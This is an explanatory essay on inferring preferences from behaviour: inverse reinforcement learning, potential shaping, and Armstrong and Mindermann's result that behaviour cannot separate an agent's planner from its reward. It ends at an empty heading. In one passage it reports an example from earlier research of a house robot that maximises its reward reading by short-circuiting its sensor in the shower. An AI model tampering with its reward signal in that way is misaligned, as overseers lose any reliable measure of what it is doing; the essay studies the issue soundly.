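# Why behaviour alone does not reveal preferences, and whether the assumptions used for humans fit other minds

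## What does it take to infer preferences from behaviour?

Inferring preferences from behaviour means working backwards from what an agent does to what it wants. Economists study this as revealed preference. Engineers have studied a version since at least 1964, when Rudolf Kalman asked whether someone watching an optimal controller can recover the objective it optimises. Machine learning researchers call the problem inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), and Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell formalised it in 2000.

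Inferring preferences from behaviour is attractive because nobody has to write the preferences down. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the largest published application they know of, a model with 360 million parameters that researchers fitted to 110 million Google Maps trips. It captured how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and route recommendations based on it improved global route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. But a route depends on how well the traveller plans as well as on what they prefer, so inferring their preferences from it requires an assumption about their planning.

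### A walk to work

Ruth walks to her office every morning. She can go straight there, or take a detour to a café and drink a coffee first. An observer notes that she takes the detour on 80 per cent of mornings.

Home, café and office are the *states* in this problem. The *actions* at home are "detour" and "straight", and the only action at the café is "drink and walk on". A *policy* describes what an agent does in every state, so Ruth's policy is 80/20 at home and 100 per cent at the café. A *reward function* gives each state and action a number that represents what she wants. The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks a reward for every step she has to wait for it; here γ = 0.9. The *value* of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows. The *environment* is everything except the reward, in this case the streets and where each one leads.

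An agent's *planner* is the function that turns its reward function into a policy, and it includes the agent's skill, limits and biases. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers the reward function from the policy, which it can only do by assuming some planner. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) call the assumed planner a *behavioural model* and point out that every IRL algorithm needs one.

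The simplest candidate is a perfect planner, which always takes the action with the highest value. It fits Ruth badly. A perfect planner mixes two actions only if they are exactly tied, and a tie gives no reason for 80/20 over 50/50. Most work therefore uses some form of *Boltzmann rationality*, on which an agent chooses better options exponentially more often and errs at random otherwise. The probability of an action is proportional to exp(β × its value):

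P(a | s) = exp(β·Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β·Q(s, a′))

Here Q(s, a) is the value of action a in state s, the sum runs over all actions a′ available in s, and β measures how reliably the agent picks the better option. At β = 0 Ruth chooses at random, and as β grows her choices approach those of the perfect planner.

The formula lets us infer values from how often Ruth takes each route. Her odds of taking the detour are 0.8/0.2 = 4, and the formula sets these odds equal to exp(β × the difference in value). If β = 1, the detour is worth ln 4, or about 1.39, more to her than the straight route. If β = 2, the same choices give a difference of only about 0.69.

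Researchers explain the randomness in more than one way. In the IRL literature, the agent usually earns a bonus for keeping its choices varied. This entropy bonus also counts toward the value of later states, though that makes no difference in Ruth's case because she has no choice left after leaving home. Economists who study dynamic discrete choice suppose instead that the agent chooses perfectly but responds to passing influences that the observer cannot see, such as rain or a late start. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) proves that with suitable scaling the two models yield the same policy, so no record of choices can distinguish them. Results from either field therefore carry over to the other.

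### What stays open when the planner is known

Suppose now that the observer knows Ruth's planner completely. It is Boltzmann-rational, with β = 1 and γ = 0.9. Suppose also that Ruth knows the streets and the café's opening hours, so her beliefs add no uncertainty. Her behaviour still does not determine her reward function.

Part of the trouble is that behaviour doesn't fix the units of reward. A perfect planner behaves the same if every reward is multiplied by the same positive number, or if the same constant is added to every reward. Adding a constant also makes no difference to a Boltzmann planner, but multiplying the rewards does unless β is divided by the same number. If we double all the rewards and halve β, Ruth's mornings look the same. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) follows the usual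 convention of setting β to 1, which amounts to choosing a unit.

*Potential shaping* is a more serious matter. Pick any function Φ that gives a number to each state, and replace the reward r by

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) + Φ(s) − γ·E[Φ(s′)]

where s′ is the next state and E averages over the states the action may lead to. The policy does not change. Kang's proof is short: the subtracted term cancels against the altered value of the next state, so every action in state s gains exactly Φ(s). Since the gain is the same for all of them, the differences between actions stay put, and the Boltzmann formula depends only on differences.

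Suppose Ruth slightly dislikes the detour (−0.41) and likes the coffee (2), with the straight route at 0. Including the coffee, the detour is worth −0.41 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.39, as the 80/20 split requires. Setting Φ to −2 at the café and 0 elsewhere lowers the reward for the coffee to 0 and raises the reward for the detour itself to 1.39. If Φ is −5 at the café instead, Ruth strongly dislikes the coffee (−3) and strongly likes the detour (4.09). The last two columns of the table show what each version of Ruth would do if the café closed, so that the detour led directly to the office, or if her discount factor were 0.5.

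| Ruth's tastes | Detour | Coffee | Takes detour | Café closed | γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes coffee, dislikes the detour | −0.41 | 2 | 80% | 40% | 64% |
| Likes the detour, indifferent to coffee | 1.39 | 0 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Loves the detour, dislikes coffee | 4.09 | −3 | 80% | 98% | 93% |

These are three quite different people, and on an ordinary morning nobody can tell them apart.

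One reward function in this family can be computed from Ruth's policy alone, by taking its logarithm. This gives ln 0.8 = −0.22 for the detour, ln 0.2 = −1.61 for the straight route and ln 1 = 0 for the coffee. The difference at home is again 1.39, so this reward also fits. It is the reward function in which Ruth is indifferent to coffee, with 1.61 subtracted from both routes. Van der Laan and colleagues show in their first lemma that the log-policy is always a reward that fits, and that shaping the true reward with minus the value of each state produces it. (For β other than 1, the reward is the logarithm divided by β.) Under this reward every state has value zero, so the reward for each step already includes the value of whatever Ruth expects to get later.

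*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) shows that a standard form of IRL, when it searches over log-policy rewards, solves the same problem as plain imitation, which fits a policy to the data without inferring preferences. An IRL method with unrestricted rewards can therefore return a reward that only restates the behaviour.

A reward function that only copies the policy is enough for some purposes. van der Laan and colleagues prove that the log-policy reward gives the right difference in value between any two policies, provided that the environment and the discount factor stay the same. "Always detour" beats "always straight" by 1.39 whichever candidate reward function is Ruth's. If the streets or the discount factor change, the guarantee no longer holds in general. Yet Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement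 learning*, motivate inferring rewards by the need to predict what agents will do in a changed environment. If the café closed, for example, the log-policy reward would still predict that Ruth walks past it four days out of five.

### One environment

Kang credits the economists Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar with working out, in 2002, which reward functions fit the same behaviour in discrete choice models. For given transitions and a given discount factor, two reward functions produce the same choice probabilities exactly when they differ by potential shaping. No amount of data on those choices can tell two such functions apart.

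Cao and colleagues proved a corresponding result for agents with an entropy bonus. For any value function, which assigns one number to each state, exactly one reward function produces both those values and the observed policy. This is plausible because, with 100 states and 4 actions, there are 400 rewards to find, but the policy supplies only 300 independent numbers, three per state, since the four probabilities must sum to one. The values of the 100 states supply the rest. The observer can therefore tell how attractive each action is, but not how much of that comes from the immediate reward and how much from later rewards.

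Inferring preferences from behaviour requires a further assumption. Magnac and Thesmar set the reward of one action in each state to zero, so that the policy, the transitions and the discount factor determine all the other rewards. Kang calls this a normalisation and not a restriction, which is right for behaviour in the original environment. But it can lead to wrong predictions when the environment changes. The café has only one action, so this method sets the reward for coffee to zero and assumes that Ruth is indifferent to it. If Ruth actually goes for the coffee, the model predicts that she will detour 80 per cent of the time after the café closes, but she will do so only 40 per cent of the time.

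Another remedy is to assume that rewards attach only to states, not actions. Cao and colleagues give exact conditions on how the actions must connect the states for one environment to be enough under this assumption. For Ruth, the assumption rules out any liking or dislike of the detour itself, so the value of the coffee comes out at 1.39/0.9, about 1.54. That answer is definite, but it is wrong if she minds the walk. In both cases the extra precision comes from the assumption.

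### More environments

The last two columns of the table suggest a solution that relies less on assumptions. We could close the café for a month and count the detours. If they fall to 40 per cent, the detour itself must be worth −0.41 relative to the straight route, and the 1.8 lost by closing the café must have come from the coffee, which was therefore worth 2.

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, classify ambiguities about an agent's reward by whether further experiments could resolve them. An ambiguity is *representational* if no experiment could. For the perfect planners they study, this covers the reward's scale (dollars or cents, as they put it) and constant shifts. It also covers constant rewards, which fit any behaviour because they make every policy optimal. An ambiguity is *experimental* if the environments observed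 so far don't separate two rewards that some other environment would. In their example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a square x. Perhaps only x has any reward, or perhaps a square y on the way has a little too. A maze in which x is at least eleven steps away and y at most four would resolve the ambiguity if the agent then heads for y.

Amin and Singh's procedure needs few environments if the experimenter can design them freely. It first offers the agent direct choices between pairs of states, many pairs at once, and halves the candidates for best and worst state each time. It then offers the agent a choice between each remaining state and a gamble between the worst and the best, and adjusts the odds until the agent is close to indifferent. For d states and a precision of ε, the number of environments grows only as log(d/ε). They concede that no real experimenter can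 rearrange an agent's world at will. But relying on a single environment can produce large errors. In their tests on ten-by-ten mazes with a top reward of 10, even the best single-maze method got the reward of some square wrong by more than 5.

Cao and colleagues need only two environments, which need not be specially designed. Suppose two Boltzmann agents of the entropy-bonus kind share a reward function but differ in their discount factors or in where their actions lead. If the difference is rich enough, their two policies together determine the reward up to a constant. They also determine its scale, because the theorem takes the level of randomness as known. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) helps explain what "rich enough" means. The reward stays ambiguous only if shaping it with one potential in the first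 environment and another in the second can produce the same shaped reward. Cao and colleagues note that two nearly identical environments may be enough in theory but still useless in practice, because small errors in the estimated policies then become large errors in the reward.

The argument so far assumes that a reward depends only on the state and the action. If it can also depend on the next state, the bonus can attach to arriving at the café instead of setting out for it. Closing the café then removes both the bonus and the coffee, so the Ruth who loves the detour also drops to 40 per cent. Ng and colleagues showed in 1999 that shaping of this kind preserves the optimal policy in every environment with the same discount factor, so observing Ruth on new streets does not help to tell such rewards apart. A change in the discount factor can still help.

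Even so, these ambiguities are fairly manageable. Mathematicians have described them exactly, some are harmless, and observing the agent in new environments reduces many of the others. But all these results assume a given planner. Amin and Singh assume that the agent is optimal, and Cao and colleagues assume the Boltzmann form with known β and γ. Van der Laan and colleagues treat γ as known because recovering it from choices takes further assumptions. Comparing two environments also requires that the agent plan the same way in both, which is doubtful if Ruth deliberates on unfamiliar streets but walks her usual route with little thought. In 2018, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann dropped the given planner and asked what an observer can learn when both the planner and the reward function must be inferred from the same behaviour.

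## Why can behaviour not separate what an agent wants from how it plans?

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes an *easy goal inference problem*. An observer with unlimited computing power receives a person's complete policy, a table of what the person would do after any sequence of observations. The observer must find any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. Christiano calls the problem easy because it removes practical obstacles such as missing data and slow computers, but he still considers it wide open.

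His reason is that predicting what people do is different from knowing what they want. With the table, an AI system can predict the human perfectly, and it can imitate the human by doing whatever the table lists. But imitation can't make it better than the human, because a perfect copy of a chess player repeats the player's blunders. To do better, the system has to know which parts of the behaviour are mistakes. This is the role of the error model, the part of a behavioural model that describes how people fall short of what they want. Christiano thinks the error model is "the main affair", but error models in IRL tend to be very simple, often just random noise.

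The system also can't learn an error model the way it learns to predict. It can check predictions against what the person did, but no similar check shows which parts of a decision were good and which were bad. Christiano grants that simple error models have worked in narrow domains where people are roughly rational, such as driving from one place to another, but he doubts they would work for designing a city or running a company. A principled theory of what the human brain optimises might not help either, because he thinks the most likely answer is something like reproductive success, which isn't what people want the system to find.

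Christiano's argument is informal. Armstrong and Mindermann stated the difficulty precisely in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), which they presented at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2018.

### Any reward function fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann keep all rewards between −1 and 1. Their policies, unlike Ruth's, always pick the same action in a given state. A planner p and a reward function R form a *planner-reward pair* (p, R), which is *compatible* with the observed policy π if p(R) = π, meaning that an agent with that planner and reward function would behave exactly as the observed agent does. Like Christiano, Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer already knows π completely.

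Their Theorem 1 states that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π.

To prove this, let p be the planner that returns π for every reward function. Then p(R) = π.

The second half of the theorem is that any planner that can produce π does so from some reward function, which is true by the definition of "can produce". Observing the policy π therefore rules out no reward functions, and it rules out only the planners that cannot produce π.

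For example, with the log-policy reward, a planner with an entropy bonus fits any policy that gives every action some probability. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that if the agent plans in some other way, the method still returns a definite reward function, but it may not be the agent's own. So a perfect fit is not evidence that the agent plans as assumed.

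The proof is so short that the theorem may seem trivial, and Armstrong and Mindermann themselves call the proof trivial. A planner that ignores its input is an odd model of a person, and one can construct similar alternatives to the theories of any science. The blog post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* describes a rival to general relativity in which tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly as Einstein's equations require. No experiment could tell the two theories apart, and this does not worry physicists.

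The post replies that the choice makes no practical difference in physics, because both theories give the same predictions, but it does matter for preferences, because someone may act on them. A comment on the post describes a man who drinks a lot of coffee. Perhaps he wants it, or perhaps he would rather drink less but can't wake up without it. Both explanations can give the same predictions about every cup he will ever drink, but someone trying to help him would bring him more coffee if they believed the first and help him cut down if they believed the second.

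Besides, the planner that ignores its input is only the quickest way to prove the theorem. Other planners that fit are quite ordinary.

### Cake or salad

Daniel eats lunch in a canteen that offers cake and salad, and he always takes the cake. Here are four compatible pairs.

| Explanation | Reward for cake | Reward for salad | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cake-lover | 1 | 0 | Picks the dish with the highest reward |
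| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Picks cake out of habit, whatever the rewards |
| Cake-hater | −1 | 0 | Picks the dish with the lowest reward |
| Impulsive salad-lover | −1 | 1 | Grabs sweet food when it is in front of him, otherwise plans well |

The cake-lover, the indifferent Daniel and the cake-hater are *degenerate pairs*. Armstrong and Mindermann show how to build such pairs from any policy π, without knowing anything else about the agent:

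- The *indifferent planner* returns π for every reward function. Combine it with a reward of 0 for everything.
- The *greedy planner* picks the action with the highest immediate reward. Combine it with the reward function R_π, which gives 1 to whatever the agent does and 0 to everything else. The highest reward is then always on the action that π prescribes.
- The *anti-greedy planner* picks the action with the lowest immediate reward. Combine it with −R_π, which gives −1 to whatever the agent does and 0 to everything else.

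All three pairs yield exactly π, but none is useful as an error model. An agent described by the indifferent or the greedy pair never makes a mistake, while one described by the anti-greedy pair makes the same mistake at every step. The impulsive salad-lover, by contrast, chooses badly in some situations and well in others, as we usually think people do.

Sensible explanations have a problem of their own, though. For any planner p, define its negative −p by the rule −p(R) = p(−R). An agent with the planner −p behaves as an agent with the planner p would if all its wants were reversed. Now take any compatible pair (p, R) and reverse both halves:

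−p(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π

The reversed pair is also compatible, so every explanation of an agent's behaviour has a counterpart that fits equally well but in which the agent wants the exact opposite. In the counterpart for the impulsive salad-lover, he loves cake (1) and hates salad (−1). He grabs sweet food when he sees it, which happens to get him what he wants, and everywhere else he acts against his own interests.

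### Paying to have the cake removed

On some mornings the canteen phones Daniel and offers, for a small fee, to clear away the cake before he arrives. He always pays, then eats salad because nothing else is left. When nobody phones, he takes the cake as before.

This looks like strong evidence that he is the impulsive salad-lover. Suppose the fee has a reward of −0.1 and there is no discounting. If he foresees that he will grab any cake he sees, refusing the offer gives him a reward of −1, while paying gives him −0.1 + 1 = 0.9. So he pays, and we don't need to change his planner to explain this. But the cake-lover from the table would never pay to exchange a reward of 1 for a reward of 0.

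But the payment rules out only that pair. The cake-lover's reward function still fits if his planner chooses well at the table but agrees to whatever a caller proposes. The cake-hater's still fits if he picks the worst dish when it is in front of him but thinks clearly in the morning, when he pays 0.1 to avoid losing 1. The indifferent Daniel still fits, with two habits instead of one. For the salad-lover's twin, whose signs are reversed, the fee is a small pleasure (0.1), and he pays because paying leads to the worse result. One can even keep the greedy planner if the reward function gives Daniel 1 for paying to have the cake taken away, as well as 1 for eating it.

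Most people would still conclude that Daniel is an impulsive salad-lover, and they would probably be right. They assume that people plan better in the morning than with a cake in front of them. If he is instead a cake-lover who can't refuse a caller, he thinks clearly at the table and poorly on the phone. Daniel's behaviour doesn't show which assumption is correct.

### Why watching longer does not help

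Closing the café distinguished the three versions of Ruth only because they all had the same planner. If the planner isn't fixed, a new environment only adds more behaviour to explain. The new observations may rule out some planner-reward pairs, as the phone call did, but by Theorem 1 they never rule out a reward function. An observer who already knows the complete policy can't rule out any more pairs by experiment, because the policy covers every situation an experimenter could set up. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore add a third kind of ambiguity to Amin and Singh's representational and experimental kinds, which observing the agent in many tasks may not resolve.

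Armstrong's earlier blog post *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* gives a simple example. An agent can press button 0 or button 1, and an outside observer controls a third button, X. The agent's entire program is to start by pressing button 0 and switch buttons each time the observer presses X. The agent may want to press button 0, with X acting like coercive brain surgery. It may want to press button 1, with X freeing it from annoying social obligations. Or X may change which button it enjoys. Pressing X more times won't show the observer which interpretation is right, because all three fit the same behaviour.

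The missing information has to come from somewhere other than behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann also put this in terms of probability. To judge how well a reward function R explains a policy, an observer has to add up over all the planners the agent might have:

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) · P(p)

The sum has no value until the observer decides how probable each planner is, which is the P(p) at the end.

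One can also fix the reward and infer part of the planner. Rawat and Rust cite work by Anderson and colleagues on professional tennis players, whose reward while serving is fairly obviously 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. By assuming this reward and restricting the form of the players' beliefs, the researchers could infer how the players thought the direction of their serves affected their chances of winning.

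How much an observer can learn about an agent's preferences depends on how much the observer assumes about the agent. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies a "no-regret" learner, roughly an agent whose average shortfall from the best policy approaches zero over time. From that assumption alone, an observer can learn which action the agent prefers in each state but not, in general, how it ranks the others. Learning more requires a stronger assumption, such as Boltzmann rationality. For Daniel's lunches, even the weaker assumption would establish that he prefers cake, but only because it rules out anyone who keeps making the same mistake forever.

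Armstrong and Mindermann see their result as an instance of David Hume's gap between *is* and *ought*, the principle that no conclusion about what ought to be follows from what is without a further premise. They call the premise needed here a *normative assumption*. The comparison works well for the word "mistake", because calling Daniel's cake a mistake means measuring his behaviour against a standard, and a list of his actions contains no standard. It works less well for wanting, since many people would count what Daniel wants as an ordinary fact about his mind, even though his behaviour does not settle it.

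### What a helper could lose

Suppose a robot has to choose Daniel's lunch for him. Its *regret* is the difference between the best value it could have achieved for him and the value it did achieve:

Reg(π, R) = V*(R) − V(π, R)

Here π is the robot's policy and R is Daniel's reward function. If the robot serves cake and Daniel's rewards are −1 for cake and 1 for salad, the regret is 1 − (−1) = 2, the largest possible. Serving salad gives the same regret if his rewards are reversed. If the robot tosses a coin, Daniel gets 0 on average either way, and the regret is 1.

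The robot can't do better than the coin in the worst case. For any policy π,

max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ · (max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R))

so whatever the robot does, some reward function makes its regret at least half as large as the worst regret any policy could incur. The proof again uses a reward function and its negative. Take the R for which the best and worst policies are furthest apart, with values M and m. A policy worth V under R is worth −V under −R, where the best achievable value is −m. Its regret is M − V in one case and V − m in the other. These add up to M − m, so at least one of them is half of that or more. For Daniel's lunch M is 1 and m is −1, and the coin splits the total evenly. (Armstrong and Mindermann's own definition of a policy leaves out chance, so a robot bound by it would risk a regret of 2 either way.) A related theorem in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial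 Intelligence* (2022) arrives at the same fraction, with an example in which the best a policy can do is alternate between two states and lose half the attainable value.

The bound concerns the worst case and doesn't predict how well a robot would usually do. A robot with good reason to think Daniel hates cake could serve salad and expect a much smaller loss. But its reason would have to include a view about how Daniel plans.

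Armstrong and Mindermann took this bound from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), which proved it for agents that see their true reward only through a faulty channel. In one of the paper's examples, a house robot gets the maximum reward reading by standing in the shower, because this short-circuits its reward sensor. If any fault is possible, the robot can't know whether the shower is really that good or baking cakes is better.

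In the reviews that NeurIPS (2018) published, one reviewer objected that Everitt and colleagues had already proved the theorem Armstrong and Mindermann were claiming. Armstrong and Mindermann replied that the earlier setting had nothing to do with inferring rewards. The reviewer disagreed, arguing that the planner in their problem plays the same part as the faulty channel in Everitt and colleagues' problem.

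The reviewer was right about the bound. Everitt and colleagues even use the same device in their proof. They reverse the true reward and then reverse the channel to match, so the agent observes exactly what it did before. They also remark that their result is not surprising, since without any limit on the faults nothing connects the observed reward to the true one. Armstrong and Mindermann concede the same about theirs. Researchers usually get around such theorems by favouring simpler hypotheses, and the reviewer advised Armstrong and Mindermann to emphasise the novel part of their paper, the argument that simplicity doesn't help here.

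## Why does choosing the simplest explanation not settle it?

Scientists always have more hypotheses than their data can rule out, and they usually prefer the simpler ones. This habit, known as Occam's razor, also gets around most *no-free-lunch theorems*, which show that no method of prediction beats any other if every possible case counts equally. Suppose Ruth has taken the detour on alternate days for twenty days. If all sequences of 21 days are equally likely, her record doesn't help an observer predict tomorrow, because one of the two sequences that still fit ends in a detour and the other doesn't. A *simplicity prior* gives simpler hypotheses a higher probability before any data come in. "She alternates" is simpler than "she alternates for twenty days and then stops", so an observer with this prior can predict that she will keep alternating.

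Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue that a simplicity prior doesn't help to choose between planner-reward pairs, in a paper first titled *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy*.

### Measuring simplicity

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of an object, written K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs it. A string of a million zeros has low complexity, because a short loop prints it. A record of a million coin tosses almost always has a complexity of about a million bits, because no program much shorter than the record itself can output it. A simplicity prior based on K gives each hypothesis a probability proportional to 2^(−K), so each extra bit halves the probability and ten extra bits divide it by 1,024.

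No program can calculate K for every object, and nobody knows its value for a person's behaviour. The argument therefore depends on comparing complexities whose values are unknown.

Machine learning researchers usually favour simple models through regularisation, which penalises complicated models during training. Rohin Shah points out in the introduction to *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity and doesn't clearly carry over to every such penalty, though Shah takes it as a sign that those penalties would fail too.

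### A short wrapper

Take any compatible pair (p, R). A program that contains both halves can output the policy by applying the planner to the reward function, so

K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + a

where a is the length of the instruction "apply p to R". A compatible pair therefore can't be much simpler than the policy.

In the other direction, a short wrapper turns any program for the policy into a degenerate pair. For the indifferent planner the wrapper amounts to "ignore the reward and return π", together with a reward of 0 for everything. For the greedy planner it amounts to "pick the action with the highest immediate reward", together with "return 1 if π prescribes this action and 0 otherwise". If the wrapper takes b bits, then

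K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(π) + b ≤ K(p, R) + a + b

This holds for every compatible pair (p, R), including the simplest one, so the degenerate pairs are at most a + b bits more complex than the simplest pair, however complicated the agent is.

How many bits a and b take depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann deal with this by defining four operations on pairs. Three of them turn a compatible pair into one of the degenerate pairs, and the fourth reverses the signs of both planner and reward function. A language is *c-reasonable* if none of these operations ever raises a pair's complexity by more than c bits. They then prove two propositions for any such language:

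- Proposition 7: the three degenerate pairs are within c bits of the simplest compatible pair.
- Proposition 8: any compatible pair and its sign-reversed counterpart are within c bits of each other.

Both proofs take only a few lines because the definition of a c-reasonable language already contains most of what they need. Every general-purpose language is c-reasonable for some c, so the important question is how large c has to be. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that in most ordinary languages, finding the action with the highest reward takes little more than a loop and a comparison.

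They also grant that someone could tailor a language to favour the right answer, for example by including a one-letter command that outputs the pair we would endorse for Daniel. That pair would then be the simplest of all, although the two propositions would still hold because the same wrappers would still work. But the designer would already have to know the answer to create such a language.

The choice of language matters less in physics, because it changes complexities by at most a constant, and enough data will outweigh any constant when the theories make different predictions. Compatible pairs all predict the same behaviour, so their relative probabilities never change, as *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out, and any advantage that a language gives to a pair is permanent.

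### How close is "close to the minimum"?

Armstrong and Mindermann call a pair reasonable if it agrees with human judgements about rationality. For Daniel, this is presumably the pair that describes him as an impulsive salad-lover, which we can call the endorsed pair. The table gives invented bit counts for two possible worlds. In the first, the endorsed pair contains a lot of information that the policy lacks. In the second, the endorsed pair is the shortest way to generate the policy.

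| Object | Endorsed pair adds information | Endorsed pair is the shortest route |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel's policy | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Indifferent pair | 1,000,020 | 1,000,020 |
| Greedy pair | 1,000,060 | 1,000,060 |
| Anti-greedy pair | 1,000,065 | 1,000,065 |
| Endorsed pair | 1,050,000 | 999,992 |
| Endorsed pair, signs reversed | 1,050,010 | 1,000,002 |

Both columns satisfy both propositions with c = 100, but they have opposite consequences under a simplicity prior. In the first column, the endorsed pair is 49,980 bits longer than the indifferent pair, so it is effectively ruled out. In the second, it is 28 bits shorter, which makes it about 268 million times as probable. Propositions 7 and 8 therefore show that some bad explanations are nearly as short as the best one, not that the simplest explanation is wrong. Under this prior, an explanation that is nearly as short can still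 be far less probable.

A NeurIPS reviewer of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper questioned its claimed proof that the endorsed pair is more complex than the degenerate ones. The submitted version assumed that describing the policy together with the agent's biases takes at least 5C more bits than describing the policy alone, where C is a constant large enough to cover several conversions between programs at once. The reviewer thought this assumption was strong and unjustified, and suspected that the authors had chosen the 5 to make the proof work. C might also be large, in which case calling the degenerate pairs "among the simplest" means little, because the number of pairs that are at least as simple grows exponentially with C. The reviewer asked for upper bounds.

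Armstrong and Mindermann's response persuaded the reviewer that the biases are complex given the policy, and the reviewer raised the score. The final version drops the 5C assumption and presents the claim about the endorsed pair as a conjecture. It still gives no upper bound. A language counts as reasonable if it is c-reasonable for a c that "we feel is intuitively low enough". If the wrappers took 300 bits, only a few dozen characters of code, the propositions would allow odds of up to 2^300 to 1 against the degenerate pairs.

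### Ten bits and the wrong sign

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from Proposition 8 that complexity can't distinguish a reasonable reward function from its negative. Strictly speaking, this goes further than the proposition. In both columns of the table, the reversed pair takes ten more bits to describe, which is enough for odds of about 1,000 to 1 in favour of the right sign, and most people would act on those odds.

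But the ten bits may favour the wrong sign. Some engineers write programs that maximise rewards, and others write programs that minimise costs. If we call the costs "rewards", the second kind of program has the form of a sign-reversed pair: its planner looks for the lowest number, and its numbers are high for whatever the agent avoids. In a language where "lowest" is a shorter command than "highest", the reversed pair may be the shorter program. The observer would then be 99.9 per cent sure that Daniel wants the opposite of what he wants, because of a quirk in the programming language.

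We can easily fix the sign by assuming that people get what they want more often than a random agent would. This assumption is very plausible, but it is also normative, since the reversed Daniel behaves in exactly the same way.

### Is the endorsed pair more complex?

Whether choosing the simplest explanation misleads the observer therefore depends on which column is closer to the truth. Armstrong and Mindermann think it is the first. Their Conjecture 9 states that in a reasonable language, the complexity of the endorsed pair is not close to the minimum among compatible pairs. A proof would need a formal definition of "reasonable", which they think would probably solve the whole problem. They can't give one, so they offer three arguments instead.

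The first reason is that human error is full of detail. In a well-known experiment on anchoring, the tendency to let an irrelevant number influence a judgement, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for various goods. An endorsed pair has to specify how strong this effect is for each person and each product, and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. From the endorsed pair one can calculate how much a person loses by their mistakes in every situation. The degenerate pairs, with no mistakes or the same mistake at every step, don't need to contain this detail. People may underestimate how much detail there is because judging others comes easily to them. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this ability to social skills, which feel simple but are very hard to write down as an algorithm.

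The second argument is that what counts as a preference and what counts as a mistake depends on who is judging. People disagree about what is rational, and the same person may answer differently on another day, so the pair of preferences and biases that a judge endorses contains information about the judge as well as the person judged. Armstrong later restated the point in *Preferences and biases, the information argument*, where he argued that a person's preferences and biases together contain more information than their complete policy.

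In *Toy model of preference, bias, and extra information*, Armstrong (2021) imagines a person bidding for milk chocolate, described as "sweet", and dark chocolate, described as "sour". In this kind of auction, her best strategy is to bid what each chocolate is worth to her. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she bids $8 for the milk chocolate and $4 for the dark, but $5 and $7 if nobody describes them. The descriptions may bias her bids, in which case she prefers dark chocolate. Or they may tell her what she is buying, in which case she prefers milk. Her policy includes all four bids, but not the fact that two of them are mistakes, or which two. Someone has to supply at least one more bit of information to settle this, and a human life contains a great many similar cases.

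Armstrong and Mindermann's last argument, which they call indicative and not a proof, is that many people have looked for a simple rule for inferring preferences from behaviour and nobody has found one. Philosophers have discussed rationality for thousands of years, and their proposals remain vague and disputed. Economists have an explicit rule, to assume that people choose rationally, but it implies that anyone who fails at something achievable wanted to fail.

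### What if the brain really has a planner and a reward function?

All three arguments face a good objection. Suppose Daniel's brain really does contain something like a reward function and something like a planner. The shortest program that behaves like Daniel might then contain them too. The indifferent planner has a copy of that program inside it, so it would be slightly longer than the pair it is meant to beat. The second column of the table shows this case.

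The argument from detail doesn't rule out the conjecture, because it shows only that the endorsed pair is complex. Daniel's policy is also complex, and the conjecture is about the difference between them. The failure to find a simple rule is weak evidence against the conjecture, because nobody who looked had the shortest program for a human being to work from. Similarly, physicists haven't found a complete theory of the universe, but few conclude that it must be complicated.

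That leaves the second argument, and a standard theorem about Kolmogorov complexity shows what it has to establish. Write π* for the shortest program that outputs the policy. Then, up to a constant,

K(p, R) = K(π) + K(p, R | π*)

The last term is the number of extra bits needed to state the pair for someone who already has π*. If π* is already divided into wants and planning, the term is close to zero and the conjecture is false. If someone has to decide case by case what counts as a mistake, and no short rule reproduces their decisions, the term is large and the conjecture is true. The conjecture therefore requires the endorsed pair to contain information that is missing from the shortest program that generates the policy, not just from the policy itself.

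Natural selection did not require a person's wants to be separate from their planning, so the shortest program for Daniel probably has many interacting parts, such as habits, drives and reactions to other people. We would have to argue about which of them count as what he wants. Conjecture 9 is therefore probably true. But it is a claim about how brains work, and Propositions 7 and 8 would hold even if it were false.

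A second objection is that the wrapper argument proves too much, since it works just as well in physics. We usually explain the history of the universe by initial conditions and laws. We could instead leave the initial conditions empty and use a single law that lists everything that ever happens. If that law contains the shortest program for generating the history, this explanation is only slightly longer than the best one. Yet hardly anyone worries that physicists will get the laws of nature wrong by using Occam's razor.

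As with the invisible angels, the choice does not affect physicists' predictions, but it does affect their answers about what would have happened under other conditions, because the law that lists everything gives the same history whatever the conditions were. Physicists can watch the same laws act on many different starting points, whereas an observer of Daniel sees his planner act on only one reward function, Daniel's own.

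### Changing the measure

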